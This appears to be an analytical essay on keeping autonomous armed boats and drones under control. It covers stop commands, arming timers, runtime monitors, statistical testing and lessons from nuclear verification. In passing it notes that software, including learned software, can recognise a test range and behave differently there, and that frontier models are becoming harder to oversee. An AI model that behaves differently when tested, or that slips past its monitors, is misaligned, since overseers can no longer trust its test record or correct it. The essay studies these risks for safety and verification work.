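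A permissive action link, the coded lock on a nuclear weapon, does not stop a president who wants to use the weapon, and its value depends on how well people protect the codes. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote that the US Air Force kept the code for a similar lock on its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros for years. The Air Force denies this. An outsider who knew only that the missiles had locks could not have told who was right.

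### Limits on area and time

An autonomous boat can carry a map of where it may go and where it may fire, and its permission to fire can expire at a set hour. Paragraph 36 of the Geneva text calls for restrictions of this sort. They limit the damage a boat can do if a fault makes it disobey, and they help prevent escalation because old permission to fire expires.

An area limit fails if the boat miscalculates its position. Satellite navigation signals are faint, and many receivers accept forged ones. The boat can check its satellite position against that of an inertial navigator, which works out position from the boat's movements without outside signals. But even a good inertial navigator drifts by about a nautical mile an hour, so after a ten-hour patrol without trustworthy satellite signals the boat may be 18 kilometres from its calculated position. The owner has to set the limit in the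 software at least that far inside the line it has promised to respect. The drift is much worse on a small drone with a cheap sensor.

Limits on ammunition are cruder but harder to defeat. A boat with four missiles can fire only four, whatever happens to its software, and a rival can often count the launch tubes in a photograph.

### When the link is lost

The owner must also decide what the boat does when it loses contact with shore. It could carry on under its last orders, hold fire and keep moving, go home, or shut down. The boat usually cannot distinguish enemy jamming from bad weather or a broken transmitter, so the same rule has to cover all three.

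Loss of contact will be common for physical reasons. An antenna on a 30-metre mast can reach a boat's antenna three metres above the water at a distance of about 30 kilometres. Beyond that, the curve of the earth blocks the direct path, and the owner needs a satellite or a relay aircraft. Even within range, a nearby jammer has a large advantage, because in open space the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If the owner transmits with 100 watts from 20 kilometres away, a jammer two kilometres away can match it with one watt, other things being equal. Directional antennas and spreading the signal over many frequencies force the jammer to use much more power or come closer. Cryptography doesn't help, because a jammer can drown out a signal without having the key.

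Jamming creates a conflict between being able to recall a boat and keeping it in action. A commander can recall a boat only through a link, so an enemy that jams the link blocks the stop command. Jamming also disables a boat that needs the link to operate, but if the owner makes the boat autonomous enough to fight on without it, nobody can call the boat back while the link is jammed. The HACMS guarantee that the vehicle would act on authenticated messages covered only those it received.

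An enemy would also have reason to steal the key that authorizes the stop command, since it could then halt a whole fleet just before attacking it. An owner can reduce that danger by giving each small group of boats its own stop key and restricting who may use it, but these precautions make a real recall slower. A forged stop command is fairly harmless to the rival, because the boats stop, but it could lose the owner the battle.

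Requiring the boat to have continuing permission to stay armed removes part of the conflict. Suppose the control station sends a signed "you may stay armed" message every few seconds, and the boat locks its weapon after two minutes without one. Jamming would then disarm the boat, whereas a boat that waits for an order to stop would stay armed. The disarmed boat could still navigate home by itself, so the owner wouldn't lose it. At 40 knots, which is fast for a small boat, it would travel about 2.5 kilometres in the two minutes before its weapon locked.

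This arrangement does much to address the fear that the boats will disobey, and it limits what a hijacker without valid keys can do. It would also reassure a rival in a crisis, because the rival could disarm the boats by jamming them. An admiral would object for the same reason. In peacetime the objection is weak, because little is lost if a patrol boat holds fire for a few hours. In war, fighting through jamming is one of the main reasons to own such boats, and the owner will want to change the rule. A state that makes a promise about lost links should therefore specify when it applies, and a rival should expect it to lapse once fighting starts.

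### Self-deactivation and how far a drone can stray

Locking the weapon is not enough for a drone that is itself the warhead, or one heavy enough to do damage when it falls. The owner can have it disable itself after a set time without contact, for instance by cutting the engine over water. The furthest it can then stray is its speed multiplied by that time. A drone that flies at 150 km/h and disables itself after 20 minutes covers at most 50 kilometres:

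150 km/h × ⅓ hour = 50 km

The rival should measure this distance from the point of last contact, not from the drone's base, and add the reach of anything the drone can fire. The figure assumes still air, and a 30 km/h tailwind raises it to 60 kilometres. If the owner keeps its drones farther than that from the rival's coast and the timer works, a drone that loses contact cannot reach the coast.

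The timer addresses the fear that a drone will disobey its owner, and the fear that it will be hijacked if the attacker has cut off the owner's contact with it. It limits escalation only by shortening the time in which a lost drone can make matters worse. The timer fails if a software fault stops the clock, or if the drone accepts a forged or replayed message as contact and resets it. An attacker with the owner's cryptographic keys could keep the drone flying indefinitely. A drone that destroys itself near a ship may also look like an attack on the ship.

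A fuel or battery limit works whatever the software does, and a rival can estimate it without seeing any code. For a battery-powered aircraft in level flight, the range is roughly

range = energy per kilogram of battery × battery's share of total weight × efficiency × (lift ÷ drag) ÷ g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Neither the speed nor the size of the aircraft appears separately. A good lithium-ion battery holds about 250 watt-hours, or 900,000 joules, per kilogram. If a rival generously assumes that the battery makes up half the drone's weight, that 60 percent of its energy becomes thrust and that lift is ten times drag, the range is about 275 kilometres. Photographs, recorded flights and wreckage would let its engineers refine each of those numbers.

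The same calculation for petrol gives a far larger figure because petrol holds nearly fifty times as much energy per kilogram. The table assumes that fuel makes up 30 percent of the weight and that 20 percent of the fuel's energy becomes thrust.

| What stops the drone | Furthest distance in still air | What the rival has to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| A timer, after 20 minutes without contact | 50 km from the last contact | The owner's clock, software and keys |
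| An empty battery | About 275 km from launch | Its own estimate of the battery and airframe |
| An empty petrol tank | About 2,600 km from launch | Its own estimate of the fuel, engine and airframe |

The timer gives a much smaller zone, but the rival has to trust it or find a way to check it. The battery limit is looser but still holds after a hijacking or a total software failure. For a petrol-driven drone, the physical limit hardly reassures anyone unless the owner fits a visibly small tank, which would reduce the drone's range in war. An owner could declare both limits so that the rival can plan around the timer and treat the physical limit as the worst case. This scheme works badly for boats, because a boat without fuel floats and drifts, and some uncrewed boats run on wind and sunlight for months.

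### A simple monitor over a complex controller

The controls described so far restrict the boat from outside or at fixed moments. Runtime assurance continuously restricts what its software may do. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the usual three-part design, called Simplex. A high-performance controller, often a learned one, normally operates the system but has no safety guarantee. A simple safe controller has limited capabilities but is reliable. A monitor selects which controller operates the system at each moment.

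On the armed boat, the complex controller would steer, track other vessels and propose targets. Before the firing circuit could close, the monitor would check a few conditions, for example that:

- an officer selected this vessel within the past two minutes;
- the boat is inside its permitted area;
- the permission to stay armed is still valid.

If any condition fails, the monitor locks the weapon and the safe controller turns the boat away. The owner then has to prove only that the monitor is correct and that the complex controller can't bypass it. It doesn't have to prove anything about the learned software, which may contain billions of numbers that nobody can fully interpret. An isolating kernel such as seL4 helps prevent a bypass. Collins Aerospace (2025) has run drone autonomy software in a sealed compartment on that kernel, using real hardware connected to a simulated aircraft.

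*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says that realistic systems with learned components still cannot be completely verified, and recommends runtime enforcement as a practical complement to testing and proof. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a monitor, flown on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center, that warned of dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as switching to autopilot without a satellite navigation signal. A proof showed that the monitor's generated code was correct, but the engineers relied on randomized tests and measurements to support the claims that it would not crash or use too much time and memory.

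This design addresses the fear of disobedience more directly than the others here, because it works even when the complex controller is wrong. It can also stop some hijackers. But it enforces only rules that engineers can turn into measurements, which leaves most of the escalation problem unsolved. Even the enforcement of restricted areas has been studied less than one might expect. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work focused more on the safety of the vehicle itself, such as avoiding collisions, than on whether a command respects the limits of the whole mission.

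The monitor also depends on its sensors. If it gets its position from the same satellite receiver as the complex controller, one forged signal gives both a false position. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes an attack that threatens HACMS-style software and runtime monitoring when either is used alone, which is a reason to combine them. The safe action can also be hard to choose. A civil drone can usually land, but a boat that locks its weapon during a real attack may be lost.

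A fault in the monitor could affect the whole fleet. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main concern about common-cause failures is a software fault shared by every identical copy. Spare copies don't help, because they contain the same fault. If forty boats misread the same flare and opened fire together, few governments would believe it was an accident. The established defence is to build the backup to a different design. An owner could, for example, add a mechanical lock that shares no code with the monitor.

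A small monitor is also easier to show to a rival than the full software. Its reliability must still be measured in trials, and the owner has to prove that the boats at sea carry the same monitor the rival was shown.

### Sharing the locks with a rival

A state that fears its rival's boats may want the rival to have these controls too. The United States took this view of PALs. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech in Ann Arbor, Michigan. He explained the idea but not the engineering. The administration wanted Moscow to know that American weapons were protected against unauthorised use, and hoped it would protect Soviet weapons in the same way, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would also have killed Americans. The Soviet Union later fitted locks of its own, although it is hard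 to say how much the speech influenced that decision.

*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines when states share such technology. Washington helped in some cases and refused in others, despite a common interest in preventing accidents. Ding explains the difference by the complexity of the technology. A government can pass on a simple idea in a speech, but an advanced lock sits deep inside the warhead, and engineers have to work together to pass on the know-how for fitting it. Each side therefore risks revealing how its weapons are built. Governments accepted that risk where their scientists already trusted each other. American and Russian weapons laboratories had that trust in the 1990s and cooperated on nuclear security, while Washington declined to share the locks with China.

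RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) accepts that early contact between experts can make later cooperation possible, but warns that helping China with AI safety could also advance its capabilities. It suggests that it may be safer to discuss risk-management procedures or incident reporting instead of technical matters.

For armed boats, that advice suits some controls better than others. The rule that a boat needs continuing permission to stay armed is as easy to explain as the principle of the PAL, and doing so reveals nothing about sensors or targeting. The seL4 kernel and its proofs are already public, so a rival can download them and run the proof checker itself. Helping a rival fit a monitor to its own targeting software would be much closer to sharing the advanced locks, because the engineers would have to discuss what the boat can see and when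 it shoots. Making a rival's boats impossible to hijack would also make them safer in peacetime, but it would prevent the helper's own cyber forces from hijacking them in a war.

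## Testing control in front of a rival

An owner that has built a stop command and a weapon lock still has to convince its rival that they work at sea. The obvious way is to run trials that the rival can observe. How much those trials prove depends on who chooses the conditions, how many trials are run and what can change afterwards.

### How open to make the tests

The least revealing option is to publish the test procedures. The navy announces which trials a boat must pass before it carries live weapons, who approves the results and what happens after a failure. This tells a rival almost nothing about the boat, but it proves only that the owner has written procedures. CNAS suggests that leaders publicly stress the importance of testing, and adds that such statements are more credible when the state also invests heavily in its test institutions. A rival can look for evidence of some of that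 spending in budgets and satellite images.

If the owner also publishes the results, the rival has to consider whether it has withheld some. A boat that fails one trial in a hundred still has about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 in a row. An owner that secretly ran the whole series twenty times could expect about one clean series to publish. Announcing the dates and the number of trials in advance makes it much harder to hide the failed series.

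The two governments can go a step further by agreeing on common standards for what a test consists of. For example, they might define "stopped" as having the weapon locked and the engine idle within ten seconds, in waves of a given height and under jamming of a given strength. Negotiating these numbers reveals a little about what each side finds difficult. A standard proves nothing about any particular boat, but it helps each side interpret the other's results and prevents later quarrels over definitions.

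An owner that invites observers to a test gives away information about the boat. The visiting officers can see how it handles and how quickly it reacts, and they may record its radio signals. They also learn that at least one boat can do what the owner promised, in conditions that the owner chose and could rehearse.

The owner gains much less from rehearsing a trial when the rival designs part of it. The rival's officers might pick an autonomous boat from the pier by hull number, choose the hour, send their own vessels towards it and decide when the stop order goes out. The owner can refuse some of these requests, but the visitors can infer from each refusal where the owner expects trouble. The drawback is that the visitors may discover how to confuse the boat.

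The most open option is to let a neutral body run the tests. Its technicians could examine classified parts of the boat that no owner would show a rival, and report only whether the boat met the standard. The rival would see less than if its own officers watched the tests, so it would have to trust the technicians' skill and independence. The owner would have to trust them to keep secrets. States would probably have to create such a body, and a single leak could end it.

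Trials that the rival helps to design are probably the best compromise for checking the stop command and the lock, because visitors can test both thoroughly without learning how the boat chooses its targets. A neutral body may be the only outsider an owner would consider allowing to inspect the targeting software.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that a boat has the same chance *p* of failing in every trial, and that one trial does not influence another. The chance that it passes all *n* trials is then

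(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find the failure rates that a clean record makes implausible, set this equal to 5 percent and take logarithms. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, which leaves

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. At any higher rate, a clean run of that length would happen less than one time in twenty. Showing a failure rate under 1 percent therefore takes 300 clean trials, and showing a rate under 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000.

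The table shows these rates applied to a fleet of drones that fly 1,000 missions, if the true failure rate is the highest consistent with the clean record.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures to expect in 1,000 missions | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260 | Practically certain |
| 300 | 1% | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
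| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 | About 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.01 | About 1% |

A stop command that works ten times in an afternoon's demonstration for visiting dignitaries could still have a failure rate of 25 percent. Even 300 trials without a failure, which would take a month at ten a day, are consistent with ten failures in 1,000 missions. To show that the chance of any failure in 1,000 missions is below 5 percent, the owner would need about 58,000 trials without a failure.

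Running 300,000 trials at ten a day would take 82 years. Forty boats testing in parallel could finish in about two years, but their results would not be independent if they all ran the same program in the same harbour on the same afternoon. A computer can simulate hundreds of thousands of encounters far more quickly. But simulated trials are useful evidence only to the extent that the simulator resembles the sea, and the rival would have to trust the simulator as well as the boat.

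One failure in 300 trials raises the highest plausible failure rate to about 1.6 percent. The owner then needs about 475 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back under 1 percent. If engineers change the software to fix the fault, they have a new program with no test record.

The owner can make better use of a few hundred trials by testing safeguards that share no parts. Suppose the stop command and a separate mechanical lock each go through 300 trials without a failure, which puts the failure rate of each below 1 percent. Both should then fail together less than about once in 10,000 occasions. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if no single fault can disable both safeguards, and the rival would have to examine the design to confirm this because it cannot learn it from the trials.

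### What clean trials leave open

The 3/*n* rule applies only to conditions like those of the trials. If the owner ran all 300 trials in daylight on a calm sea, with its best crew at the controls, the result is weak evidence that the system would stay under control in a storm at night. The two sides can reduce this problem by drawing the conditions by lot from an agreed list. They can also make the trials harder than ordinary service, so that the failure rate in service is probably lower than the measured rate.

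An attacker, unlike bad weather, searches for the one input that works. A boat may ignore a million random radio messages and still obey a single well-made forgery. For this reason the HACMS attackers, who had the helicopter's source code, tested its defences far better than random faults could have. But a rival invited to attack a boat in a joint trial has a reason to hold back its best jamming or hacking method, because the owner will find out and repair the weakness. The trials then cover only the attacks that participants are willing to reveal.

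Random trials can also miss situations simply because they are rare. If a flare that looks like a missile launch turns up on one patrol in 10,000, then 300 randomly chosen trials have about a 3 percent chance of including at least one. Testers can and should fire flares on purpose, but they can stage only the situations that somebody has already thought of.

Testing boats one at a time also reveals little about how they behave in groups. Forty boats form 780 pairs, and each boat may react to what the others do. CNAS points out that even fairly simple algorithms have interacted in complex ways in other settings. Both governments worry most about an encounter between one side's boats and the other's, which neither can test alone. They could learn a good deal by putting unarmed boats from both fleets in the same stretch of water. Each side would see some of the other's tactics, so the first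 such trial would probably use older boats, or software that only keeps each boat at a distance from the others.

Learned software adds uncertainty because nobody wrote the rule it follows. CNAS describes systems that perform well in the laboratory, sometimes better than people, and then fail dramatically when conditions change. A boat that has learned from pictures of grey patrol vessels might recognise every vessel in the trial and later misread one painted white. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, are becoming harder to oversee. That matters for a weapon if such a model plans its missions, chooses its targets or supervises its other software, but it hardly matters for a boat that runs a small image classifier under fixed rules.

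Software updates limit the test record that any one version can build up. An owner that tests ten times a day and changes the software every month gets only about 300 trials of each version, so it can never show a failure rate much below 1 percent. It can build up a longer record for a lock or a monitor that it seldom changes, which is a good reason to keep those parts separate from the targeting software. According to CNAS, the pressure to cut testing short has historically been highest just before and during wars. Those are also the times when the software is likely to change fastest and the rival most needs the old results to hold. Inspectors would have to check whether the boats at sea run the version that passed.

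### Measuring each other's nuclear tests in 1988

The superpowers' best-known joint test grew out of a dispute about measurement. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), usually called the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments said they were complying, but the US Senate had not ratified the treaty, and some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough.

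American analysts estimated the size of Soviet nuclear explosions from seismic waves that reached stations outside the Soviet Union. Hot rock beneath Nevada weakens these waves, so a bomb in Kazakhstan sends out a stronger signal than the same bomb in Nevada, and the analysts had to correct for the difference. When they applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton test in Alaska in 1965, it gave 300 kilotons. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), US Air Force advisers chose a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, to make sure they didn't underestimate Soviet tests. Largely as a result, Washington spent much of the 1980s accusing Moscow of "likely" violations that technical reviews could not confirm.

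President Reagan wanted to measure the yield of nuclear tests at the test site itself. At their Washington summit in December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to try this in a Joint Verification Experiment, with one explosion on each side's territory and scientists from both countries taking measurements.

The Americans preferred a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drilled a second hole about ten metres from the bomb's hole and lowered an electrical cable into it. When the bomb went off, the shock wave crushed and shortened the cable, and instruments recorded its length every fraction of a millisecond. Scientists could then calculate the size of the explosion from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock. The result was sensitive to small errors in the distance between bomb and cable. Near the treaty limit, an error of one metre changed it by about 50 kilotons.

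The Nevada explosion took place on 17 August 1988 and the one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The Nevada result embarrassed the hosts. Press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite put the CORRTEX readings at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit, while distant Soviet seismic stations measured 140. The American government insisted that the test had stayed under the limit, and it may well have, since CORRTEX had a declared uncertainty of 30 percent. A White House statement of 14 September (Reagan Library, 1988) nevertheless said that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and non-intrusive.

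The experiment shaped a new protocol to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, which let each side use the cable method on the other's territory for any test with a planned size above 50 kilotons, and carry out on-site inspections for those above 35 kilotons. The visitors brought and operated their own instruments. To protect the host's secrets, they had to fit each cable with an "anti-intrusiveness device" that blocked any signal unrelated to the size of the explosion. The host supplied the device from types that both sides had approved, and neither side could touch it unless the other was watching.

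The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, credits the experiment's success with bringing about ratification. That probably overstates its role, because the governments agreed to the experiment only after relations had begun to improve under Mikhail Gorbachev. But the experiment did give them procedures they had already tried. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the contact with American physicists mattered more than the procedures.

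Van der Vink and Paine are much more critical of CORRTEX. It needs a hole drilled in advance at a known site, so it is useless for detecting secret tests. They argue that American officials promoted it for that reason, to keep negotiators working on a limit on large tests instead of a complete ban. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that had helped set up seismic stations in Kazakhstan and wanted to show that a ban could be verified. But a former Pentagon official had described the same strategy in print in 1988. The same year, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that well-calibrated seismic measurement would do about as well as CORRTEX.

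An owner of armed boats could use the same tactic, offering impressive trials of the stop command year after year to avoid discussing whether its boats may fire first in peacetime. A rival should decide what it needs to know before it accepts an invitation to a trial.

The Nevada readings also show why the two sides should agree beforehand on what counts as a failure. The treaty's negotiators had allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. A navy that promises to stop its boats within ten seconds needs a similar margin. Without one, its rival could accuse it of breaking the promise because the boats took 10.3 seconds to stop in an otherwise successful trial.

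### Finding a warhead on a Soviet cruiser in 1989

A year later, the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences tested whether radiation detectors could detect a nuclear warhead on a ship. Nuclear cruise missiles at sea had become an obstacle in the talks on reducing strategic arms, partly because nuclear and conventional versions often look identical. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Cochran, 2011) gives the American organiser's account. Gorbachev reportedly ordered the navy to provide a real warhead over the strenuous objections of the head of a Soviet weapons laboratory.

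On 5 July 1989, five American scientists boarded the cruiser *Slava*, anchored off Yalta. The Soviet navy said it had left one nuclear-armed missile in its launch tube and removed the rest. The Americans placed a germanium detector on the tube, about 70 centimetres from the warhead. Radioactive materials emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, which this kind of detector measures precisely enough to identify the material. A KGB officer watched the scientists to enforce a ten-minute limit, but they also ran the detector during set-up and calibration and collected about 24 minutes of data.

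The detector registered 393 gamma rays a second above the warhead, 36 on the empty tube next to it and 11 on the open deck. The energies of the gamma rays showed that the warhead contained uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the essential materials of nuclear weapons. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues estimated in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (1990) that the same equipment could probably have identified these materials from four metres away.

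Soviet teams ran most of the day's other experiments. Helicopters carrying neutron detectors found the warhead from about 70 metres. Two truck-mounted detectors missed it. One was on a ship alongside and could not distinguish the warhead from the natural radioactivity of the cruiser's steel. The other was on shore, too far away. Fetter and colleagues also calculated that a layer of tungsten inside the launch tube would have hidden the warhead from their own detector, although inspectors might have noticed the tungsten. A positive reading was therefore strong evidence of a warhead, much stronger than a negative reading would have been of its absence.

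Fetter and colleagues concluded that inspections like this one do not reveal detailed information about a warhead's design, but the Russian weapons laboratories later disputed this. Cochran reports that scientists at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, compared the measurement data with a library of American designs to find the best fit. He heard that they had worked out the general type of warhead, which in his view did not harm Soviet security. The hosts had controlled where the detector stood and tried to control how long it stayed there, but they could not control what the visitors compared the data with at home. A navy that lets a rival film its boats has the same problem, because the rival can compare the film with how its own software behaves.

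Testing can also expose the tester. Some months after the experiment, Cochran learned in Moscow that Soviet forces had used the neutron-detecting helicopters to count warheads on American ships.

The experiment's effect on later agreements is hard to find. In September 1989 the two governments set the cruise missiles aside so that the rest of the talks could go ahead. That December General Colin Powell, the top American military officer, rejected a proposal to store the ships' battlefield nuclear weapons ashore. He objected that reloading them in a crisis could send an exaggerated signal, and that nobody had found an effective way to verify such a step. Less than two years later, President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each pledged to take those weapons off their surface ships, without a treaty or joint verification.

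Cochran considers the demonstration more important than the physics, because policymakers who ignore a report will notice scientists on a warship's deck with reporters present. In 2011, after the dispute had ended, the recording was still the only unclassified one of its kind, and Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026) cites the experiment in a discussion of how anyone could prove that a satellite carries a warhead.

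### Why software is harder to measure

In 1988 the scientists measured the size of each explosion, which was what the treaty limited, so one measurement settled whether that explosion complied. The protocol then allowed them to measure every later test above 50 kilotons. A trial of an armed boat measures only how it behaves that day, while the rival worries about how it will behave later, when no inspector is present.

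Physics also helped the nuclear scientists. Uranium-235 emits the same gamma rays whoever owns it, and a bomb cannot detect a measurement and reduce its yield in response. Software, however, can behave differently under test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. An owner could program a boat to recognise a test range from its coordinates, and learned software might come to behave differently there without anyone intending it. Unannounced trials in ordinary waters would be harder to recognise, but an owner may hesitate to let a rival interrupt a real patrol.

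The nuclear procedures would carry over to a boat trial better than the nuclear measurements would. The visitors could bring their own stopwatches, cameras and radio receivers, and both sides could keep copies of the data. A filter approved by both sides could pass on the time of the stop order and the state of the weapon lock while blocking the boat's sensor data. This would be considerably simpler than drilling a hole next to a nuclear device, and the filter would closely resemble the anti-intrusiveness device.

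### Whether to help a rival test

A government that takes joint testing seriously will teach its rival something about testing, and many officers would object to that. A trial that reveals why a rival's boat loses its target in heavy rain also shows its engineers what to fix, and the repaired boat is a better weapon. Even CNAS, which favours more testing, says that making AI systems work as intended is part of fielding effective forces. The paper *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists strengthening a rival in this way among the dangers of cooperating on AI safety, along with exposing sensitive information and giving the other side opportunities to do harm. It says the size of these risks depends on the area of cooperation.

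But an accident-prone rival may be worse, because its accidents can kill a state's own sailors. Washington reasoned the same way about coded nuclear locks, and RAND suggests that the United States may again want safer competitors. A state that knows its rival tests slowly and thoroughly also has less reason to rush its own boats into service.

In war, each government would be glad if the other's boats broke down, but in peacetime the same faults can start a war. There is less disagreement about sharing some test methods than others. Better methods for testing a stop command or a lost-link rule make a boat safer but add little to its power in battle, so a government can share them without giving up much military advantage. Methods for testing target recognition in rain and smoke also improve the boat's aim, so the officers' objection to sharing them is strong.

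Safer boats could still lead to more accidents if they encourage the rival to send out more of them. Suppose that shared testing halves the failure rate per patrol and the rival, now confident in its boats, runs three times as many patrols. The number of failures then rises by half. When a government offers to help with testing, it should therefore also ask for a limit on how many armed boats patrol the disputed area.

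## Inspecting software without giving away military secrets

An uncrewed boat that stopped on command in 300 trials can go to sea the next morning with different software and no visible change. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist who has studied disarmament since 1985, points out that the same craft can attack under an operator's remote control or on its own, and that only the control software would differ. He adds that a state could let inspectors read the program, then quickly load a modified version after they left.

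A few technicians can replace a boat's software in minutes, and satellites cannot see the change. Inspectors therefore have to establish both what the software does and whether the boats at sea are running it. But the owner has good reasons not to let them see the software at all.

### Why states turn inspectors away

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, two American political scientists, think the same difficulty has prevented most arms control. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a state that might arm in secret and a rival that wants to be sure it does not. Inspections have to make cheating likely enough to come to light, but they must not reveal so much else that the inspected state becomes easier to attack. If one ignores the discounting of future gains, the condition on cheating is

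*q* × *S* ≥ *G*

where *q* is the chance that cheating comes to light, *S* is the value the deal creates by avoiding an arms race or a war, and *G* is what the cheater expects to gain after costs. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that the deal is worth 100 and cheating gains 30. Cheating then has to come to light at least 30 percent of the time. Spies and satellites might manage 10 percent and inspectors 60. But if the inspectors also learn where the air defences are weak, their government may do better by attacking than by keeping the deal, so the other state will not let them in.

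In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, some weapons inspections also endangered Saddam Hussein. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but he also lived there. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also guarded him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Iraq obstructed the inspections that endangered Saddam, and senior American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons.

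Britain had a similar worry between the world wars. It opposed inspections of armies and air forces because they would have exposed its military weakness, which a First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". It accepted limits on battleships, which could be checked without inspections because battleships took years to build and spies could see them in dockyards.

Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics or timing. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight at all. They call this a political choice, and argue that verification requires some mutual trust at a time when both sides feel very vulnerable. An honest state may therefore have several reasons to refuse inspectors, so a refusal is weak evidence of cheating.

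Source code is especially sensitive. A rival's engineer who reads it may find a flaw that lets her side disable a boat's sensors or take control of it, and the same flaw will work on every boat that runs the code. The owner may not learn that the flaw has been found until the attack. Even code that reassures a rival can help it in a war. If the program treats any vessel more than 500 metres away as harmless, a rival that knows this can keep its patrols beyond that distance in peacetime and attack from 510 metres in a war. Understandably, Türkiye put on record in Geneva that nothing in the text obliges it to share source code.

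The danger of revealing software depends on what it does, however. The seL4 kernel's code is public, so anyone can search it for flaws. An owner could also publish the program that locks the boat's weapon, since its security should depend on secret keys. The target-recognition software is much more sensitive because an enemy could run a copy, try millions of disguises and keep the ones that work.

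### Counting missiles under the INF Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union found a way round the problem in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Early in the talks, the Americans proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, but the Soviets refused. Coe and Vaynman report that American policymakers eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar.

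The final treaty relied on declarations and counting. According to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), the Soviet Union declared 133 sites and the United States 31, and inspectors visited all of them within 90 days to check the declared numbers. By May 1991 the two sides had eliminated 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet. Each side could also make short-notice inspections, 20 a year at first, then 15 and finally 10, for a total of 185 over thirteen years. Across all types of inspection, the United States carried out 851 and the Soviet Union and its successor states 540.

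The treaty's hardest problem was a factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals. It had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters and railcars. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website, describes how up to 30 American inspectors lived near the plant and watched its gates day and night, but could not go inside. They checked the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25.

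An X-ray machine called CargoScan measured the length and diameter of that stage while the missile was still in its canister. Eight times a year, the Americans could also choose a canister to be opened. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* describes a dispute in March 1990 over whether CargoScan was ready for use, during which a missile left the site.

Counting worked for the intermediate-range missiles covered by the INF Treaty because they are large and making them takes a factory. The treaty allowed none, so a single SS-20 in the wrong place was a violation. Destroying a missile also removed it permanently, whereas the owner of a forbidden program could delete it in front of inspectors and reinstall it from a memory card that evening.

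The treaty worked badly for a feature that nobody could see, a missile's range. It ended in 2019 after a dispute over a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. Both governments agreed that the missile existed but disagreed about how far it could fly. *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2018) reported that Russia refused to let Americans examine it, and the treaty's inspection rights had expired 17 years earlier. A month after refusing, Russia displayed the missile's canister to foreign officers, but Washington stayed away, arguing that a static display could not prove the missile's range. A boat's ability to fire by itself is even harder to see, because range depends on physical features such as fuel tank size.

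### Opening only the part that fires

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes letting inspectors examine only the parts of a weapon's software that matter. Many experts have assumed that inspectors would have to read all of it, since any part they skipped could hide a program that controls the gun. Under the proposal, the owner divides the system into "verification zones", which inspectors may examine, and "quarantine zones", which stay secret. Inspectors assume that AI may be running anywhere in a quarantine zone.

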